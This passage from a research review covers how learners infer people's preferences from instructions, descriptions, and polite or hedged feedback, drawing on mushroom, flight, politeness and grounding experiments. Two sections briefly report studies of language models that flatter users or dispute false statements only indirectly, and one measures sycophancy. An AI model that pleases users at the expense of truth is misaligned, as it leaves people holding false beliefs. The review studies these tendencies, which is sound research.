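On later patches, the description is worth more than the instruction. Only 28 of the 84 contain a spotted red mushroom. In the other 56, a tourist given the instruction has to guess, which earns −⅛ on average, so the instruction is worth ⅓ × 1 + ⅔ × (−⅛) = 0.25. A green mushroom appears in 64 of the 84, and a tourist who knows about green does well in all of those. Over four patches, the description averages (−0.333 + 3 × 1.277)/4 ≈ 0.87 per patch, compared with (1 + 3 × 0.25)/4 ≈ 0.44 for the instruction.

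Real guides would normally choose among more than three mushrooms. Sumers and colleagues found that having more options favours instructions, because an instruction can always single out one mushroom, while a description of one feature often can't.

The table also shows a problem for the theory, which implies that a guide who cares only about the tourist's basket should exaggerate. The false statement "Spotted is +2" scores higher than the true "Spotted is +1" at every horizon, because the exaggerated value makes the tourist less likely to pick something else by mistake.

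### Working backwards to the teacher's wishes

A pragmatic learner reverses this calculation. For every possible set of weights, it asks how likely a guide with those weights would have been to choose this utterance in front of this patch:

P_L1(w | s, u, H) ∝ P_S1(u | w, s, H)·P(w)

Here s is the visible patch and w is the set of weights. After "take spotted red", the learner concludes that spotted red was probably the best of the three, so it lowers its estimate of blue even though the guide never mentioned blue.

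*Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design*, a 2022 workshop paper by Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues that preceded the experiment, relates this to inverse reward design, a method for handling badly specified reward functions. In that method, a system treats the reward function an engineer wrote as evidence of what the engineer wanted in the situations they had in mind, rather than assuming the function is right everywhere. An utterance can be treated the same way, except that a speaker can also have unseen situations in mind.

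The learner therefore has to know how far ahead the teacher was thinking. In the workshop paper's simulations, a learner that assumed a long horizon when the teacher cared only about the visible patch drew lessons that were too general, and did worse than a literal learner. To reduce this risk, the learner can treat H as unknown too, and add up the results for several possible values:

P_L1(w | s, u) ∝ Σ_H P_S1(u | w, s, H)·P(H)·P(w)

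The form of the utterance helps the learner infer how far ahead the teacher was thinking. Teachers with a short horizon favour instructions, so an instruction suggests that the teacher was thinking about the current patch, and the learner generalises from it cautiously. A description suggests that the teacher had a longer horizon.

### What the mushroom guides chose

Sumers and colleagues then asked people to be the guide. Each participant advised 28 tourists, who would visit one, two or four patches, and picked the most helpful utterance from drop-down menus of nine instructions and 16 descriptions. After excluding people who failed comprehension or attention checks, the researchers had 99 participants and 2,772 utterances.

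As the model predicts, participants mostly gave instructions to tourists visiting one patch and descriptions to the rest. Sumers and colleagues then fed the utterances to several learners. They also let each learner continue by trial and error for 25 choices, and recorded its regret, the reward it missed by not always choosing the best mushroom available.

| Learner | Average reward over all patches | Regret after 25 choices |
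|---|---|---|
| No advice | – | 12.14 |
| Literal | 0.79 | 10.23 |
| Pragmatic, assumes H = 1 | 0.83 | 9.76 |
| Pragmatic, assumes H = 4 | 0.91 | 9.67 |
| Pragmatic, told the true H | 0.93 | 9.42 |
| Pragmatic, infers H | 0.94 | 9.55 |

Random picking would earn 0 on average, and a tourist who knew every weight would earn 1.75. After a single utterance, the best learner earned a little over half as much as that tourist.

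The learner that inferred the horizon outscored the one that was given it by only 0.01, and it did worse on regret. If people followed the model exactly, the true horizon would be extra information and should not lower the score. Some participants presumably thought further ahead than the itinerary required, or less far.

For the learner that inferred the horizon, the average combines a gain of 0.42 over the literal learner on the 1,203 instructions with a loss of about 0.07 on the 1,569 descriptions.

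The gain on instructions comes partly from how the literal learner is defined. Given "take spotted red", a literal learner learns nothing about the value of spots or redness and guesses whenever that mushroom is missing, so almost any inference about the guide's reasons would improve on it.

The loss on descriptions comes from the exaggeration problem. The pragmatic learner assumes a guide will say whatever produces the best picks, so on hearing "spotted is +1" it still assigns substantial probability to the real value being +2. Participants almost always told the truth, even when a false value would have earned the tourist more, so the literal learner's assumption that descriptions are true was usually correct. Sumers and colleagues propose adding truthfulness to the speaker's aims, which would let the learner infer more from each description. People may well have other aims that the model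 omits, such as being kind.

The menus limit how far these results apply to ordinary feedback. Every option had an exact meaning that guide and tourist shared, so the experiment removed grounding as a source of error. Participants could not hedge, complain or describe two features at once. They also had a number to report for each feature, and people without one may be less exact.

### Typed messages about flights

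*Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022) applied similar reasoning to messages that people typed. Pairs of Amazon Mechanical Turk workers played a customer and an assistant booking flights. The customer received eight weights between −1 and 1 for features such as the airline, the price and the number of stops. In each of six rounds, both players saw three flights. The customer described the best one in the first round. After that, the assistant could guess, gaining 25 points for a correct choice and losing 100 for a wrong one, or give up 20 points to ask for another description. Customers therefore had a reason to write messages that would still help in later rounds.

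The 813 games produced 2,568 messages. Some picked out one flight by its price ("i like the flight that is $64"), and others listed everything the customer liked and disliked. Many did a bit of both, as in "one stop that is short".

Earlier systems usually identified the flight that such a message referred to, then looked for preferences that would make that flight the best choice. This discards any other information in the wording. If one flight is both expensive and run by JetBlue, "the JetBlue flight" and "the expensive flight" refer to the same option, but the first suggests that the customer cares about the airline.

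In Lin and colleagues' model, the customer's words can come from either of two sources:

P(u | θ, M) = α·P_action(u | θ, M) + (1 − α)·P_reward(u | θ)

Here θ is the customer's list of weights and M is the set of flights on the screen. P_action is the probability that someone with those weights would want a particular flight and refer to it with these words. P_reward is the probability that they would use these words to describe the weights themselves, whatever flights are available. Lin and colleagues call the share α nearsightedness and set it to 0.5. It has much the same role as 1/H in the mushroom model. Neural networks trained on the game messages supplied the probabilities, and the learner updated its beliefs about the weights after each message.

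Lin and colleagues tested each learner on 1,000 new sets of three flights, counting how often its estimated weights favoured the same flight as the customer's true weights. Guessing would score 33%.

| Learner | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Infers preferences only from the flight referred to (α = 1) | 52.8% |
| Infers preferences only from the wording (α = 0) | 57.8% |
| Combines both (α = 0.5) | 59.1% |
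| Uses whichever source was better in each round, chosen in hindsight | 62.9% |

A learner that knew three of the eight weights exactly and nothing about the rest would score about 60%, so the combined model recovered useful information but far from all of it. Most of its advantage over the two-stage method came from reading messages as descriptions, and adding the flights contributed 1.3 points. The gain from the flights grew during a game. Customers tended to repeat their strongest preferences, while each new choice of flight revealed something about all eight weights.

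The benefit of modelling the speaker is harder to determine. Lin and colleagues also tried two learners that inferred the weights directly from the words, without modelling how likely a customer was to choose those words over others. They scored 53.6% and 52.7%. The paper compares these figures with the combined model's 59.1%, but that model also used the flights, which neither learner did. The closer comparison is with the wording-only model, which scored 57.8%, four or five points higher than the two learners. Even this gain required a list of alternative messages, for which the researchers used short messages from the training data.

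The test set was the 91 highest-scoring games, in which the players had understood each other best. Scores might be lower with less articulate customers. The weights were also random, so a learner could not use ordinary expectations, such as that most people prefer cheap flights. Those expectations might have helped with real customers.

A fixed α treats every message as half about this flight and half about flights in general. A customer who says "i like the cheap jetblue flight" may have a lasting preference for JetBlue or may just be identifying the option. The 62.9% in the last row gives some idea of how much a learner could gain by telling these cases apart, though some of the gain from a choice made in hindsight will be due to chance.

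### When the learner is wrong about the teacher

A pragmatic learner draws stronger conclusions than a literal one, so it risks larger errors if its model of the teacher is wrong. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) examines this risk for demonstrations, in which the person acts instead of speaking. It contrasts a literal person, who does what is best, with a pedagogic person, who chooses actions that teach.

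Suppose a robot has to learn whether it may walk on the grass. If the grass is allowed, a literal person is equally likely to walk on the grass or the pavement, while a pedagogic person always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. If the grass is forbidden, both stay on the pavement. The robot sees someone on the pavement. A literal robot, which assumes the person is literal, lowers the probability that the grass is allowed from ½ to ⅓. A pragmatic robot, which assumes the person is teaching, lowers it to zero, because a teacher would have walked on the grass if it were allowed. If the person was just walking home, the pragmatic robot has become certain, on very little evidence, that the grass is forbidden.

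Milli and Dragan prove that the payoffs for the four pairings of person and robot always fall in the same order, provided that both share the same goal:

1. Pedagogic person and pragmatic robot do at least as well as pedagogic person and literal robot, because the pragmatic robot's behaviour is by definition the best response to a pedagogic person.
2. Pedagogic person and literal robot do at least as well as literal person and literal robot, because the pedagogic person has adjusted to this robot and, by assumption, never does worse as a result.
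3. Literal person and literal robot do at least as well as literal person and pragmatic robot, because the literal robot's behaviour is the best response to a literal person.

A robot that reads a teacher too literally therefore never does worse than one that reads a non-teacher as a teacher, so the literal robot is more robust in this sense.

A designer, however, can choose the robot but not the people who use it. Which robot is better therefore depends on how much the pragmatic robot gains with pedagogic people, how much it loses with literal ones, and how common each kind is. The proof's ordering does not determine any of these, so it is not enough to decide which robot to build. If pedagogic people are common and the gain is large, the pragmatic robot is still the better choice.

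The experimental evidence is more troubling for pragmatic learners. Milli and Dragan used demonstrations from 60 people who moved through a grid in which some colours of tile might lose them points. In one condition, people were asked only to score well. In the other, they were told that a learner would watch and that they would earn the learner's points too. The literal robot did better than the pragmatic one in the first condition, as expected. It was also slightly ahead in the second, where people were trying to teach, although that difference was not statistically significant. The pragmatic robot had no advantage there even though it used a model of teaching that psychologists had fitted to these demonstrations.

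One reason is that people vary. The teaching model described only 70% of the people trying to teach better than the literal model did. In simulations with that mix of teachers, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points but stayed above the literal robot's, so people must also differ from the model in other ways.

Milli and Dragan tried to improve the pragmatic robot's model of the person by mixing the literal and pedagogic models. The mixture predicted people's demonstrations much better, but the robot's accuracy did not improve. They also show that better prediction can make inference worse. In their example, a person has one of two goals, and one kind of behaviour is compatible with both. A model that matches the observed behaviour exactly gives the two goals even odds when the behaviour is ambiguous. A model that predicts behaviour less accurately gives odds of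 two to one for the second goal, and infers the correct goal more often.

It is right more often because the second goal is twice as common in the data, while the robot assumes that both are equally likely, and the two errors cancel out. The example shows that fixing one assumption can hurt if another is still wrong. This is not evidence against accurate models in general, but a robot in someone's home will have several wrong assumptions at once.

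Sumers and colleagues respond to the warning by having the learner infer the horizon. Their results support this to some extent, since that learner beat both learners that assumed a fixed horizon. The remedy understandably worked better there than it did for demonstrations. A guide who gives an instruction instead of a description reveals something about how far ahead they are thinking, while someone walking on the pavement gives no comparable sign of whether they are teaching.

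But inferring the horizon corrects only one possible mistake about the teacher. The learner in the mushroom game was still wrong about exaggeration, and this hurt its performance on more than half of the utterances, where Milli and Dragan's argument gives reason to expect trouble. On present evidence, a cautious design would infer the reasons behind instructions and take plain descriptions at face value. It is unknown whether that holds outside the menus, because descriptions in ordinary speech seldom include an exact number.

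### Preferences that the instruction leaves out

Teachers sometimes leave a preference that matters out of their instructions. Someone who asks a household robot to "prepare an apple" may always wash fruit first but not think to mention it. In *Inferring the Unspoken*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI models can infer such preferences from the user's past behaviour. The benchmark has 5,000 test cases set in simulated homes, offices and shops. Each contains three earlier episodes of behaviour and a new, incomplete instruction in a different scene. The 290 preferences cover details of single actions, where things belong and how to handle them, and the order in which to do chores.

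Xu and colleagues compared three ways of planning: the model went directly from the episodes to a plan, first put the user's preference into words, or received the correct preference from the researchers. They measured error as the number of steps one would have to add, remove or replace to get the correct plan. The revised version of the paper includes two models from 2026: OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which received written logs of the episodes, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which received video frames.

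| Planning method | GPT-5.5, placement and handling | GPT-5.5, order | Gemini 3.1 Pro, placement and handling | Gemini 3.1 Pro, order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directly from the episodes | 6.07 | 21.92 | 8.72 | 24.51 |
| Preference put into words first | 2.41 | 12.48 | 4.28 | 12.57 |
| Correct preference supplied | 0.14 | 9.77 | 0.16 | 10.24 |

A correct plan had about 16 steps for placement and handling, and about 36 for order. Once the models had the correct placement preference, they planned almost perfectly, so nearly all of the placement error came from failing to infer it. Order was difficult even with the correct preference. Putting the preference into words roughly halved the error in most cases, although Xu and colleagues found that much of the improvement came simply from prompting the model to consider preferences.

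A model can predict some of these preferences with almost no evidence about the user. Without the earlier episodes, GPT-5.5 still named 82% of the placement and handling preferences correctly, compared with 92% when it had them. Its accuracy on order preferences fell from 78% to 19%. General knowledge is enough to guess that milk goes in the fridge, but it helps little in predicting whether a particular user wipes the table before or after unpacking the shopping.

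Leaving something unsaid means opposite things in this benchmark and in the mushroom game. When a guide in the mushroom game mentions green, the pragmatic learner infers that the textures probably matter less, since a helpful guide would have described the most important feature. In the apple example, the user may not mention washing because it matters every time and the robot should already know that. To choose between these readings, a learner needs an idea of what the teacher thinks it already knows, which is the mutual knowledge that Grice's account requires. Xu and colleagues' benchmark does not test this ability. Its data are synthetic, and its instructions are incomplete by design, not because a user thought the rest was obvious.

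## Tests of hedged, polite and indirect wording

Sumers and colleagues' model of the mushroom guides left out kindness. Kindness matters to a learner because it changes how people word criticism. For example, someone who thinks a poem deserves the lowest rating may say only that it "wasn't terrible".

### Three aims behind one remark

Yoon, Tessler and colleagues (2020), in *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals*, extended the Rational Speech Acts model to explain such remarks. In a typical scenario, Bob asks Ann how good his poem was, and Ann privately rates it between zero and three hearts. She may want to inform Bob, to make him feel good, and to come across as a person with a particular balance of honesty and kindness. If the poem deserves s hearts, the utility of an utterance w is

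U(w; s) = ω_inf·ln P_L1(s | w) + ω_soc·E[V(s) | w] + ω_pres·ln P_L1(φ | w) − C(w)

Each ω is the weight on one aim. The first term is high if Bob would guess the true rating after hearing w. The second is the number of hearts he would expect, whether or not the poem deserves them. The third is high if w leads Bob to think that Ann has the balance φ, which is the balance she wants him to see in her, from 1 (only informative) to 0 (only kind). C(w) is a small penalty for extra words.

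The third term makes indirect wording attractive. "Terrible" makes Ann look honest but unkind, and "amazing" suggests that she may only be trying to be nice. "Not terrible" doesn't literally fit a zero-heart poem, but it is also too vague to count as real praise. The best explanation for it is that Ann cares about both honesty and kindness.

To test the model, Yoon and colleagues asked 202 people to choose Ann's words from two menus, one with "It was" and "It wasn't" and the other with "terrible", "bad", "good" and "amazing". Each participant read 12 scenarios, which combined the four ratings with three goals for Ann: to be informative, to be kind, or both. When Ann had both goals, participants chose more negated phrases for poor work than when she had only one. The instructions did not mention how she wanted to appear.

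The full model explained 97% of the variation in these choices, but a version without kindness explained 96%. Both figures may be inflated because participants almost never chose some of the options. Yoon and colleagues therefore compared the models with Bayes factors, which penalise a model that could fit almost any data. The data were at least 50,000 times more probable under the full model than under the next best one. Only the full model reproduced people's strong preference for "not terrible" and "not bad" when the work deserved zero hearts and Ann had both goals.

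| Ann's goal | Weight on informing | Weight on kindness | Weight on self-presentation | Balance she projects (φ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Kind | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Both | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.54 | 0.36 |

These weights are hard to interpret as motives. Adding kindness to Ann's goals did not lower the fitted weight on informing, and the weights depend on which aims the model includes. When the model leaves out self-presentation, the weight on informing under the "informative" goal is 0.82 instead of 0.36.

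### Working back from "not terrible"

A listener who knows that speakers soften criticism can try to undo the softening. A small version of the model is enough to show how. Suppose a poem is either bad (zero hearts) or good (three hearts), with equal probability. A literal listener gives the good poem a probability of 0.1 after hearing "bad", 0.6 after "not terrible" and 0.9 after "good". These three numbers are invented for the example. Leaving out self-presentation and the cost of words, the speaker chooses by

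P(w | s, φ) ∝ exp[φ·ln P_L0(s | w) + (1 − φ)·E(hearts | w)]

Here φ is the speaker's actual balance between informing and kindness. If φ is ½ and the poem is bad, the three options have these utilities:

- "bad": ½ × ln 0.9 + ½ × 0.3 ≈ 0.10
- "not terrible": ½ × ln 0.4 + ½ × 1.8 ≈ 0.44
- "good": ½ × ln 0.1 + ½ × 2.7 ≈ 0.20

The speaker therefore says "not terrible" 40% of the time, "good" 31% and "bad" 28%. The same calculation for a good poem gives 32% for "not terrible". A listener who hears "not terrible" should put the probability that the poem is good at 0.32/(0.32 + 0.40) ≈ 0.44, for an average of 1.33 hearts. Repeating this for other words and other values of φ gives the following estimates, in hearts.

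| Words | Literal listener | Speaker only informs (φ = 1) | Equal weights (φ = ½) | Speaker is only kind (φ = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Bad" | 0.3 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 1.5 |
| "Not terrible" | 1.8 | 1.70 | 1.33 | 1.5 |
| "Good" | 2.7 | 2.66 | 1.99 | 1.5 |

Praise loses much of its value as evidence when the speaker might just be being kind, but criticism keeps most of its value because a kind speaker would have avoided it if possible. The literal meaning of "not terrible" is slightly favourable, but from a speaker who cares equally about being informative and being kind, it is evidence that the poem is bad. A learner that counted the phrase as mild praise would move its estimate of the poem's quality in the wrong direction.

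People make this kind of correction. In *Talking with tact* (Yoon, Tessler and colleagues, 2016), 35 participants read what a speaker had said about someone's cake or talk, and whether the speaker wanted to be honest, nice or mean. They guessed the speaker's true opinion on a scale of one to five hearts. Participants inferred a lower opinion from praise by a nice speaker than from the same praise by an honest one. For negative words, niceness made no difference. When a speaker who wanted to be mean said "amazing", participants inferred a below-average opinion, presumably because they heard sarcasm. The model could not reproduce this result.

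Another 45 participants saw the speaker's true opinion and words, and judged the speaker's goals. They thought a speaker who truthfully said "terrible" was honest and not especially mean.

Participants in each of these experiments knew either the speaker's goal or the speaker's opinion, and had to infer the other. A robot whose owner says "not terrible" would have to infer both. An independent measure of its performance could help it tell the two apart, since an owner who says "good" after obvious failures is probably being kind.

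### Treating a hedge as weaker evidence

A speaker may also soften a remark because they are unsure. The literal learner in the shape game could not take that doubt into account, and "I think Yellow is bad" (a sentiment of −16) moved its estimate for yellow to about −15.1.

"Kind of" may lower the score, say to −8, but it leaves the noise variance at ½. If the learner treats "I think" as a sign of noisier evidence and raises the variance to 25, the same update gives

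25 × ⅓ × (−16) / (25 × ⅓ + 25) = −4.0

The value of this shows when the teacher later says firmly that yellow is good (a sentiment of +16, with a variance of ½).

| How the learner treats the first remark | Sentiment | Noise variance | Estimate for yellow | Variance of the yellow average | Estimate after the firm remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the hedge | −16 | ½ | −15.1 | 0.5 | 0 |
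| Treats it as a matter of degree | −8 | ½ | −7.5 | 0.5 | 3.9 |
| Treats it as doubt | −16 | 25 | −4.0 | 6.3 | 14.5 |

A learner that ignores the hedge gives the guess as much weight as the firm statement, so the two cancel out and it ends up at 0. A learner that records the doubt mostly follows the firm statement.

The variance of 25 is arbitrary, though, and a large variance gives a remark too little weight if the teacher was only being polite. In this kind of regression, a remark's weight is inversely proportional to its variance, so an owner who habitually says "I think" would have to complain 50 times at a variance of 25 to have the same effect as one blunt complaint at a variance of ½. Treating every hedge as doubt could easily work worse than ignoring hedges.

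Tact causes a different problem with hedges of degree. If a teacher says "kind of bad" to mean "awful", the learner should make a larger change than the words suggest. Other teachers mean the phrase literally, so any single rule for "kind of" will be wrong for some teachers. A learner could instead estimate each teacher's habits, but only if it sometimes finds out whether a hedged remark was right.

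### Language models choosing polite words

Learners built on language models may have picked up how people hedge from human text, so they may not need a separate rule for each hedge. Several tests have used Yoon and colleagues' scenarios to examine how models choose polite wording, which is a different skill from understanding it.

Zhao and Hawkins (2025), in *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, gave the original menus to 11 models from 2023 and 2024. They used rank correlation to compare each model's choices with people's, where 1 means the same order. GPT-4o scored 0.75, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct 0.73 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.41. The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 0.11 and often failed to answer in the required format.

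The better models also preferred "wasn't terrible" for a poor performance when the speaker wanted to be both informative and kind. But they usually gave the same answer every time, whereas people's answers varied. They matched people least closely when the speaker's only goal was to be informative, and sometimes kept softening criticism that people would have given directly.

In a second experiment, Zhao and Hawkins removed the menus and collected free responses from 156 people and three models. Negated adjectives such as "not terrible", the focus of the earlier work, were rare. Of 1,248 responses, 527 rated the work with an adjective in the way Yoon and colleagues had studied, and only 35 of those used negation. Negated adjectives are therefore a convenient test case for politeness, but a learner that handled them perfectly would still miss most polite criticism.

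Human judges preferred the models' responses over people's in 66% of comparisons. But the models used more negative politeness than people did (hedging and indirectness, which avoid imposing on the listener), even where people built rapport by giving compliments or showing interest. The judges' preference doesn't show that a recipient would draw the right conclusion from a response, and Zhao and Hawkins warn that the extra hedging could mislead.

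This also matters for experiments that use a language model in place of a human teacher, as Xi and colleagues did with GPT-4. If the model hedges where a person would give a compliment, a learner trained on its feedback could learn the wrong meaning for hedges.

In *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) fitted Yoon and colleagues' equation to the choices of commercial models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They varied how much each model could reason before answering. A small reasoning budget raised φ, which ranges from 0 to 1, by about 0.23, meaning that the wording came across as more informative and less kind. A medium budget had about the same effect.

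Instructions affected the models more than they affected people. When Murthy and colleagues told the models to make someone feel good rather than give informative feedback, the fitted weight on self-presentation rose, while φ and the weight on informing fell. They had proposed in advance that this combination would be a sign of sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of the truth. But the prompt was close to an instruction to be sycophantic, so a stronger test, which they also suggest, would use models trained to be sycophantic.

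They also tracked two smaller open models during preference training, using two feedback datasets and two training algorithms. The dataset that emphasises harmlessness led to more weight on kindness than the one that emphasises truthfulness and following instructions. Most of the change came in the first quarter of training, and the choice of starting model affected the final weights more than the dataset or the algorithm did. Feedback may therefore give developers less control over this balance than they expect, at least with one pass through the data.

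The fitted weights describe a pattern in multiple-choice answers. Interpreting such weights as motives requires caution with people, and even more caution with software. Neither study shows whether a model that produces "not terrible" for a bad poem would correctly interpret the phrase when a user says it.

### Models interpreting indirect remarks

*Evaluating Large language models on Understanding Korean indirect Speech acts* (Koo, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tests language models with pairs of short scenes that end in the same sentence. In one scene, a woman getting ready to go out asks her husband about the weather, and he answers, "It's nice outside." In the other, the husband has spent the day lying on the sofa, and she says the same sentence to suggest that they go out. The model has to use the context to tell the two meanings apart.

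The test has 240 scenes, half of them direct and half indirect, with four possible intentions to choose from. Koo and colleagues gave it to 12 models from 2023 and 2024 and to 52 Korean adults. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for some of them.

| | Direct remarks | Indirect remarks |
|---|---|---|
| People | 75.2 | 80.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 69.2 | 74.7 |
| GPT-4 | 84.7 | 58.1 |
| Mistral Large | 83.6 | 55.6 |
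| Solar 10.7B | 84.4 | 45.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 63.6 | 36.7 |

Several models beat people on direct remarks, but this is a warning sign, because a system that always chose the literal meaning would get every direct remark right and every indirect one wrong. People misread some remarks of both kinds, and so did Claude 3 Opus, the only model without a large drop on indirect remarks. The other 11 models scored an average of 31.6 points lower on indirect remarks than on direct ones.

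Statements that served as requests or suggestions were the hardest kind of indirect remark. People got 72% of these right, Claude 3 Opus 63% and Mistral Large 38%. On statements that expressed a feeling, such as "Cheolsu is a chef" said in praise of his cooking, people scored 91%, Claude 3 Opus 88% and Mistral Large 75%. This is a problem for a learner, because it can often detect praise from tone alone, but missing a request leaves it doing the wrong thing.

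Some of the errors may come from the test itself. In one scene, a staff member tells people queuing outside a restaurant, "It's sold out." The answer key labels this a suggestion to go elsewhere, but all 52 people and all 12 models took it as information, so the key is probably wrong. By contrast, 51 people and 10 models recognised "It's too cold", said while pointing at an air conditioner, as a request.

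The multiple-choice format may also understate what the models understood. When Koo and colleagues had models explain the remarks in their own words, GPT-3.5 scored 79 out of 100, compared with 50 on the multiple-choice version, but the graders gave partial credit, so the scores are not directly comparable. All of these models are now old, so the results are better evidence that a gap can exist between models' understanding of literal and indirect meaning than of its size in current systems.

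More recently, Havaldar, You and colleagues (2025), in *T-FIX*, asked models to rate the politeness of conversation snippets and explain their ratings. They then scored how much the explanations used criteria that psychologists had approved, one of which is hedging. For instance, an explanation earned full credit for noting that "seems defective" avoids a definite claim. Six models available in January 2026, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, scored between 0.64 and 0.90 out of 1, depending on the model and the prompt.

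Recent models can notice a hedge and say why it sounds polite, but these scores don't measure how strongly a model takes the hedged claim. "Seems defective" could come from a tactful reviewer who is certain of the defect or from someone who has barely looked at the product, and a model can rate the politeness correctly without distinguishing the two. Across the benchmark's seven tasks, Havaldar and colleagues also found no consistent relationship between explaining like an expert and getting the answer right.

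### Differences between languages and cultures

In Yoon and colleagues' equation, cultures could differ in how much weight speakers give to kindness, how much kindness listeners expect, and how much value a rating has to its recipient. Their model also predicts that someone who wants to *appear* informative will be more negative than someone who is informative. They speculate that a group could become steadily harsher as its members try to look honest.

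Speakers may soften their wording out of habit as well as strategy. *Bounded Rationality Limits Pragmatic Optimization in Politeness* presents a model in which speakers balance what works for them against what their community usually says. If convention has much influence, a listener who takes a softened remark as deliberate kindness may infer too much about the speaker.

A learner therefore needs to interpret the same words differently in different communities. If it is adjusted to one community, it could overestimate its performance in another.

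*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) compares how seven language models correct users in English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba. The researchers put false statements into requests for study materials or academic papers, and labelled the phrases in which each model disputed or affirmed the statement. In Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba, most responses that disputed a false statement did so only indirectly, for example by calling it "highly controversial".

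This fits the common view that speakers of these languages rely more on context. But five of the seven models praised users most in Hindi, while earlier research describes praise as more restrained in South Asia than in America. A model's behaviour in a language is therefore poor evidence of how people speak it, and someone building a learner for Hindi-speaking teachers could not safely rely on model-written examples.

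For the German responses, both native speakers rejected some labels that a colleague had assigned from an English translation. Words that looked like praise in English ("vivid", "practical") did not count as praise in the original. A learner that translates feedback into English before scoring it could make the same mistake.

### From interpretation to the right lesson

Even a learner that interprets a remark correctly may not change its beliefs in the right way. *Pushback in a Haystack* measures belief change, but with the model as the teacher and people as the learners. Three hundred English, German and Chinese speakers rated the accuracy of a false statement before and after reading a model's response to it.

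After responses that corrected the statement indirectly, without any affirmation, English speakers rated it inaccurate only 28.7% of the time and German speakers 28.6%. Explicit refutation raised these figures to 46.7% and 43.8%, and was the only response that reliably moved either group's beliefs in the right direction. The Chinese speakers changed their beliefs significantly only after affirmation followed by indirect correction. They were better educated on average than the other groups, so this difference may not be due to language.

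Indirect wording only partly explains these low figures. The responses the researchers collected averaged about 47 lines, only two or three of which disputed the statement, and the subjects were technical. Some participants probably missed the correction. A short remark such as "maybe not ideal" would be easier to notice but might be no easier to interpret.

None of these experiments tested what an artificial learner learns from a human teacher's polite or hedged feedback. The live games of Sumers and colleagues come closest, but the analysis did not compare hedged remarks with plain ones. Researchers could use the same game to do this by asking some teachers to be considerate and others to be blunt, giving both groups the same reward functions, and comparing the weights their learners recover. That would also show how much people soften criticism for a machine, which Yoon and colleagues'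 scenarios could not show because every speaker and listener was a person.

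## Robot and game experiments on linking words to features

The tests of polite and hedged wording relied on the listener knowing what the speaker was talking about. A robot often doesn't know this, and then judging the speaker's tone well doesn't help.

Most of the robots in the experiments below carry a cup of coffee across a table, past a laptop, a few other objects and a person. Even in this simple scene, grounding can fail in five ways.

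- The robot may have no feature for the word. If it measures only its distance to a bowl, "Don't spill on my laptop" has nothing to act on.
- One phrase may fit several features. A laptop is rectangular, metal and electronic, and a warning about it could concern any of these properties.
- The reference may depend on the scene or on what the robot just did. "Stay away" probably means the laptop if the arm has just brushed past it, and the person if the arm has just swung towards their face.
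- An instruction may name a movement or a whole task. "Put it down" could mean just opening the gripper, or finding a clear spot first.
- Limited data may tie a word to something that merely accompanies it. If every path that avoided the laptop also happened to pass close to the person, the robot may learn that "avoid the laptop" means "approach the person".

The shape game had almost none of these problems because its designers wrote the word lists by hand and gave the learner every feature it needed.

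### Learning the links from rewards alone

Hanjie, Zhong and Narasimhan (2021), in *Grounding Language to Entities and Dynamics for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether a learner could work out the links without such help. They built Messenger, the message-delivery game that Xi and colleagues later used. Each of its twelve characters and objects, such as a mage, a thief and a plane, can hold the message, be the goal where the message must be delivered, or be an enemy. A short manual gives their roles in the current game, but the learner sees each character only as an arbitrary symbol and isn't told which symbol is the mage. The learner gains half a point for picking up the message and a point for delivering it, and loses a point for touching an enemy or reaching the goal without the message.

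Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk wrote the 5,316 sentences in the manuals, so a thief might be called a "crook" or a "mugger", and an enemy "a formidable adversary".

A learner can find many of the links by counting how often words and symbols occur together. If the word "aircraft" turns up in exactly those games that contain a certain symbol, the two probably belong together. Hanjie and colleagues blocked this shortcut for some entities by always showing them together in training. The mage, the orb and the sword appeared in the same games, so the word "mage" accompanied all three symbols equally often, and the learner had to interact with the symbols to find out which one it named. If the learner reads in the manual that the mage has the message, and then gets the message by touching one of the three symbols, that symbol must be the mage.

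In the second of the game's three stages, a learner that relied on counting won 85% of the training games whose entities appeared in varied combinations, but only 22% of those whose entities always appeared together. EMMA, the model that Hanjie and colleagues designed, won 96% and 95% respectively. For each symbol on the screen, EMMA compares a learned list of numbers with a similar list for every sentence in the manual, and gives most weight to the sentences that match best. It then uses the weighted mixture of sentences to represent the symbol when choosing a move. Wrong matches make EMMA run into enemies and lose points, so training on rewards gradually corrects them.

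The table shows the percentage of unseen games that each learner won.

| Learner | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links from counting | 66 | 41 | 2.7 |
| EMMA | 85 | 85 | 10 |
| Correct links supplied | 97 | 87 | 80 |

The characters stand still in stage 1 and move in stage 2. Stage 3 adds duplicate characters that differ only in how they move, so the mage who flees from the player may be the goal while the mage who chases the player is an enemy. EMMA won 10% of these games, compared with 80% for a model with the correct links and 84% for expert human players. EMMA's main obstacle was therefore linking words to the right characters, rather than playing the game. It had learned what "mage" refers to but not "fleeing", which requires comparing positions over several moments.

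Negation also caused problems. When the researchers sometimes replaced a sentence such as "the mage is an enemy" with "the mage is not the message" during training, EMMA's win rate on unseen stage 2 games averaged 59%. The standard deviation across three training runs was 33 points, so evidently only some of them learned the links.

Researchers have continued to use Messenger as a test. *Learning to Model the World with Language* (2023) reported some success on stage 3, where the baseline methods could not learn the game at all. *SmartPlay* (2023) adapted Messenger to test language models, but added advice to identify the goal objects first, because even people find the manuals hard to follow. In *Language-conditioned world model improves policy generalization by reading environmental descriptions* (2025), the learner can use entities' movements as well as rewards to link the entities to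 the text.

All of these agents can learn by trial and error. That is acceptable in a game, but a household robot can't learn what "laptop" means this way because it could damage objects, for example by pouring coffee on them.

### Turning commands into reward functions

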